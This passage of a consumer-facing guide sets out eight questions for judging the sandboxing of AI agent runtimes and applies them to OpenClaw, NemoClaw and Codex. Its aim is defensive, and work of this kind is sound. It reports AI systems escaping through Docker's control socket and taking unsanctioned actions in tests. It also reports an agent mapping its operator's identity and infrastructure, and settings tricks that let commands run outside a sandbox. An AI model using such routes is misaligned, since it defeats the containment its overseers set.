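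| 5 | What can it contact? | Network settings, and the list of tools that run outside |
| 6 | What does the security policy exclude? | Security policy, often a file called `SECURITY.md` |
| 7 | Do fixes come quickly and remove the root cause? | Advisory list and release notes |
| 8 | Has an outsider tested the whole runtime? | Research papers and published audits |

### Is it on, and what enforces it?

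Ideally, a new installation runs every shell command in the sandbox and refuses to run any if the sandbox can't start. A runtime's default protection is poor if the user has to turn the sandbox on, as in OpenClaw, or if commands run unprotected when the sandbox fails to start, as in Claude Code.

A project's overview page may not be enough to judge its runtime's protection. The October 2026 text of OpenClaw's *Security* says that the runtime "ships with conservative defaults" and that people who keep them are "in good shape". But the defaults it describes mostly control who can contact the Gateway and the agent. A separate setting controls where commands run, and it is off by default. A hurried reader of OpenClaw's configuration reference could miss this, because the sample settings show "non-main" mode and only a comment beside it marks "off" as the default. The "non-main" mode leaves the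 main session out of the sandbox, so the agent could still run commands on the host from Ana's own chat.

Ana can also test the sandbox by asking the agent to use its shell to create an empty file with an unusual name in her home folder, then looking for the file herself. If it is there, the command either ran on the host or could write to her home folder from the sandbox. If it isn't, the sandbox probably confined that command, although another tool or session may still run on the host. The agent's own reply is weak evidence because the model may lack information about where its command ran.

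A good answer to the second question names a mechanism, such as a container, a virtual machine, Landlock or Seatbelt. Inspecting only the text of commands is a poor answer, because a shell may interpret the text differently from the filter. A vague description is also a poor answer. For example, TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, tries to score the sandbox from which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, using only public statements. OpenAI described the sandbox as "highly isolated" but named no mechanism, and that phrase could describe an ordinary container or a virtual machine.

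Protection also depends on how much of the runtime the mechanism covers. Many coding agents sandbox the shell but run their file tools on the host. Docker's *Sandbox Mode* describes a more complete arrangement that runs all of the agent's processes inside a virtual machine.

### What can it change, read and contact?

A runtime should store its sandbox rules where neither a command nor the model's tools can change them. DeepSeek Harness handles this poorly, because one command inside its sandbox could switch off its restrictions.

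The tool list for sandboxed sessions in OpenClaw's configuration reference denies the `gateway` tool, which gives access to the runtime's settings, and the tools for scheduling tasks and using connected devices. OpenClaw rejects a model's request to run a single command on the host while a sandbox is active.

Many runtimes have overrides for unusual cases. These are acceptable when only the operator can set them, but protection is poor when the model can, as in OpenClaude. OpenClaw puts "dangerously" in the names of most of its riskiest settings, so Ana can search her settings file for that word. One of these settings lets a container join another container's network. Another allows mounts from outside the approved folders, although the runtime still refuses credential and system folders.

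OpenClaw's audit command lists known dangerous settings that are turned on. But a clean result is only limited evidence of safety, because Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw's auditing code detected one kind of risky call only when it was written in a particular way.

The host should share one folder with the sandbox and very little else. Sharing the home folder, or the whole disk as Claude Cowork did, is a poor choice. Giving the sandbox access to Docker's control socket is just as bad, since the large models AISI tested reliably used it to escape. Docker's Sandbox Mode shares the working folder with write access but makes the agent's configuration folder read-only.

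OpenClaw lists extra shared folders under `binds`. It combines the general list with each agent's own, so a user has to check both. By default, all conversations with one agent share a container and files. A stricter setting gives each conversation its own.

Keys are harder to trace. *Secure agent setup*, part of the documentation for the open-source project Apache Magpie, describes three ways an agent can expose them. The agent may read a credential file to save the user a step, or follow a planted request to reveal a key. It may also inherit a key through an environment variable, which a user who checks only the shared folders would miss.

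The best answer to the fifth question is no network access, or access to a few named sites. Open access is a poor answer, and so is a long list that includes sites where anyone can publish files. Thieves can use those sites to upload stolen data, as the s1ngularity thieves did through GitHub.

Ana also has to consider the tools that run outside the sandbox. By default, an OpenClaw agent with the message tool can send messages to other conversations and through other messaging services, even when its commands have no network access.

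Users can also weaken a good network setting when they install software. OpenClaw can install extra software when it creates a container, but the container then needs network access, a writable system folder and administrator rights. A user who wants one more program may therefore loosen three protections and forget to restore them. Building the program into the container's image beforehand avoids this.

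### What does the project's record show?

A good security policy specifies whom the runtime trusts and covers reports of a misled model getting past the sandbox. A runtime falls short if it has no policy, or if its policy excludes a protection the user relies on. OpenClaw's policy suits Ana if she is the only user, but it excludes many of the failures that would affect her if she shares a Gateway with someone she doesn't trust. OpenClaw's September list also treats access between sessions on the same Gateway as intended behaviour, and this access is on by default.

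A non-specialist can judge a project's fixes by reading its five most recent serious advisories and checking two things: how long each complete fix took, where the dates are given, and whether it removed the cause of the flaw or only blocked one more instance of it. For example, OSV's record of the flaw in OpenClaw's settings tool describes a fix that removed the cause. Several advisories with the same cause are a bad sign, even if every fix was fast.

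A fix in the advisory list may not match how the runtime behaves now. According to an OpenClaw advisory, version 2026.2.21 fixed a flaw that left the containerized browser without its internal sandbox. But OpenClaw's September configuration reference says this browser always starts without that sandbox, because containers lack the kernel features it needs. The developers may have reversed the change or found another way to reduce the risk. The browser is off by default, but anyone who turns it on should not assume that the February fix still applies.

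An outside test is good evidence of a runtime's protection if it attacked the complete runtime, reported the version and settings, and was repeated on a newer version. Tests by the vendor alone are weaker evidence, but a vendor's account of its own failures is more informative than a general assurance. Anthropic, for example, writes that many of its "most surprising security failures" involved the access boundaries around its agents.

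### When to stop

Some poor answers should end the assessment, at least until the user changes the configuration:

- the sandbox is off
- only the runtime's own checks enforce it
- something inside can change its rules
- the host shares Docker's control socket, the home folder or the whole disk with it

In each case, the boundary that the other questions cover is missing or easy to bypass. For instance, a strict network rule gives little protection if a misled model can delete it.

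An open network should also end the assessment if the sandbox contains anything confidential. If the sandbox contains only public data, such as weather forecasts, and can't reach other devices on the home network, an open network just lowers confidence.

Poor answers about policy, fixes and outside tests usually only lower confidence in a runtime, because a new project can be well designed before anyone has tested it. A published escape with no fix, as in Terrarium, is an exception and should end the assessment.

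### OpenClaw, NemoClaw and Codex

The table applies the questions to OpenClaw, NemoClaw and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The dates are months in 2026 and refer to the evidence, not the runtime's release. "Open" means the evidence considered here does not answer the question. It counts as neither a pass nor a failure, like the "inconclusive" verdict in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison of sandboxes.

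| Question | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| On after installation? | No (September) | Yes, around the whole agent (May) | Yes (August) |
| What enforces it? | Host's kernel, through a container, once on (September) | Host's kernel, through a container (May) | Host's operating system (July) |
| Can anything inside change the rules? | Sandboxed sessions lack the settings tool (September) | Test attacks on settings and core code failed (May) | The agent could create a missing settings folder (April) |
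| What does the host share? | Not the agent's normal working folder (September) | Limited folders, with keys out of direct reach (May) | The project folder, with write access (April) |
| What can it contact? | No network for commands (September), but messages can go out (October) | Filtered sites, but messages can go out (May) | Outbound network blocked (August) |
| What does the policy exclude? | Prompt injection without a bypass, and hostile users on one Gateway (September) | Open | Prompt injection, according to one reply (April) |
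| Are fixes quick and thorough? | Often quick, but similar mistakes recur (September) | Open | One escape fixed, another report closed without a fix (April) |
| Outside test of the whole? | Yes, all 16 attacks worked with the sandbox off (May) | Yes, 11 of 16 attacks worked (May) | Only of parts (April) |

OpenClaw as installed fails the first question, and the assessment ends there. If Ana turns the sandbox on for all sessions, the next four answers are fairly good. The main remaining weaknesses are that the container shares the host's kernel and the Gateway stays outside the container. The 16 attacks are weak evidence about this configuration.

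None of the answers about NemoClaw ends the assessment. Of the four runtimes Pirch and colleagues assessed, they rated only NemoClaw as having full network filtering. They found that an agent could still register new tools and redirect trusted ones to untrusted programs, which a strict network rule would not prevent. NemoClaw depends on OpenClaw's fixes as well as its own, so Ana would have to follow both projects. She would also need to find NemoClaw's security policy before relying on the runtime.

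Codex has better defaults than OpenClaw. Daniel Vaughan's blog about Codex (2026) reports that its default sandbox uses operating-system mechanisms to block outbound connections on Linux, macOS and Windows. A personal blog is weaker evidence than OpenAI's documentation, so a user should check that the installed version does this.

The third question is the most serious for Codex. OpenAI closed Cymulate's report that the agent could create a settings folder containing a command that Codex would then run outside the sandbox. If the current version still allows this, the assessment should end there. A user can look for the fix in the release notes and check projects for a new hidden folder before restarting Codex.

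NemoClaw therefore passes the questions where a failure can end the assessment, as does OpenClaw when its sandbox is on. Codex passes them only if this gap is closed. None of the three does well on all eight questions.

### Published scoring schemes

georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* announced the closest thing to a common score for agent sandboxes. TechRadar dates the taxonomy to March 2026. It scores seven layers separately: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Its strength scale runs from 0 to 4:

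| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | A command with full network access |
| 1 | The confined program can get around it | A proxy setting that programs may ignore |
| 2 | Separate software enforces it, and the operator can change it | A container, in many cases |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it and nobody can loosen it during the session | Landlock or Seatbelt |
| 4 | Hardware enforces it, or the protected thing isn't there | A microVM, or a key that never enters the sandbox |

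A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how precisely the operator can set each control. The scheme uses the strength scores to judge protection against seven threats. Data theft counts as "addressed" only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. Claude Code scores 3 for files, 3 for network and 1 for credentials, so its protection is partial. Adding nono, a tool with a credential score of 3, would change the result to "addressed".

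That result could be misleading because the calculation doesn't depend on which sites the network rules allow. Claude Code and nono would get the same result even if the rules allowed sites where anyone can publish files.

The scoring instructions, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, sensibly give no credit for planned features or security certificates and require the lower score in doubtful cases. But if a protection is off by default, the published score still reflects what it does when it is on, and the scorer only adds a note about the default. OpenClaw could therefore get a high network score for a restriction that most new installations don't apply.

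Two careful scorers might also disagree about OpenClaw. Under the instructions, a sandbox with no network device scores 4, but a layer cannot be stronger than the isolation it depends on, and a container scores 2 or 3 depending on its kernel restrictions.

The taxonomy scores a combination of products by taking the highest score for each layer. This works only if every command has to pass through all of the products. OpenClaw's approvals and its container cover different commands, so combining their highest scores would describe a level of protection that no single command receives. The scores also don't reflect whether a product is kept up to date. The sandbox product e2b gets 4 for isolation because it uses a microVM, even though its self-hosted version had an outdated engine when Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined it.

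georgebuilds marks the scheme as pending community review and invites corrections. TechRadar reports that nearly all of the scores for its 26 products come from documentation, not from hands-on tests. The project provides a program that tests a sandbox from inside, but this program can mistake some virtual machines for no isolation at all, and it can't see logs kept outside. TechRadar also criticizes the taxonomy for not measuring what happens after an escape or how quickly a person hears about suspicious activity.

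AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which is for researchers who test AI models, classifies isolation by the tools a model can use, how well the host resists an escape, and which networks the model can reach. Researchers then choose the isolation that suits the risk of the test. The toolkit offers Docker containers for simple cases and virtual machines for high-risk ones.

Ana can use the same method. An agent that only tidies spreadsheets needs fewer tools and less isolation than one that reads strangers' web pages and runs commands. AISI's three categories don't cover how quickly a project fixes flaws or what its security policy excludes. AISI helped the research organisations METR and Apollo Research adopt the toolkit, which suggests it is practical, but doesn't show that a particular sandbox will contain an agent.

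OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of ten leading risks for AI agents and a short guide to securing them. TechRadar describes both as useful checklists that don't produce a comparable score. They can help a reader notice a missing protection, but a reader who ticks every item still learns little about how strong each protection is.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose not to combine their measurements into an overall score because operators have different priorities. The eight questions have no overall score either, because a fast patching record should not make up for a sandbox whose rules the agent can change. Unlike the taxonomy, the questions cover policy, fixes and outside tests, but they leave out resource limits and most logging. Someone who runs agents for a company should add questions about both.

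### What good answers cannot show

Good answers can't rule out an undiscovered flaw, and they apply only to the version and settings that Ana checked. An update, a new plugin or another shared folder can change several answers.

A sandbox can also reveal a lot to the agent inside it even when all its restrictions hold. AISI ran OpenClaw in a sandbox whose only outside network access was through internal proxies to language models, and told the agent to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name, learned about part of AISI's cloud systems, and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. Some clues were domain names in network settings and security certificates, which a user checking for secret files would probably overlook.

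The questions don't cover the model either. Vaughan reports that in cyber tests by AISI, 15 of 19 unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, while five other models took none. The same runtime could therefore be riskier with one model than with another. A change of model is a reason to watch the agent more closely, even if the sandbox settings stay the same.

### What a user can do in any case

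The most effective precaution is to run the agent on a separate machine that holds nothing valuable. This protects Ana's files even if the whole sandbox fails, although the agent may still reach other devices on her home network. A virtual machine is a reasonable substitute if it shares only the necessary folder. A separate user account on the same computer gives less protection because both accounts use the same kernel, but it can stop ordinary commands from reaching her private files.

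OpenClaw's May guidance for agents shared by a company team also suits a cautious home user. It recommends a dedicated browser profile and dedicated accounts, and warns against signing the runtime into personal Apple or Google accounts or a personal password manager. If the runtime is signed into any of these, the agent may reach Ana's private data even if her files are on another machine.

By default, an ordinary OpenClaw installation lets only programs on the same machine contact the Gateway, but OpenClaw's ready-made container images also accept connections from other machines. Anyone who uses one of these images for extra isolation also needs to require a login.

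Each key should give the agent only the access it needs. Ana can give the agent its own email account instead of a key to her main one, and set a spending limit on its key for the language model. If each runtime has its own keys, she can cancel one runtime's keys without disrupting the others. She should replace any keys that a flaw could have exposed.

The workspace should contain no secrets. The agent needs only the dates and the heating column to compare heating costs with temperatures, so Ana can copy just those from `household.csv` into the forecast folder. She should also start the runtime from an account whose environment variables contain no other keys.

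Ana should promptly update the container software and any virtual machine, as well as the runtime. She can subscribe to the project's security notices, but she should install ordinary releases too, since fixes sometimes come out before the notice. After a large update, she should repeat the file test and answer the first five questions again.

If a task doesn't need a shell, a user can turn the shell tool off. OpenClaw's hardened baseline from May, for example, blocks shell commands and the file and automation tools, and keeps the Gateway local. The user can then give tools back to individual agents when those agents need them.
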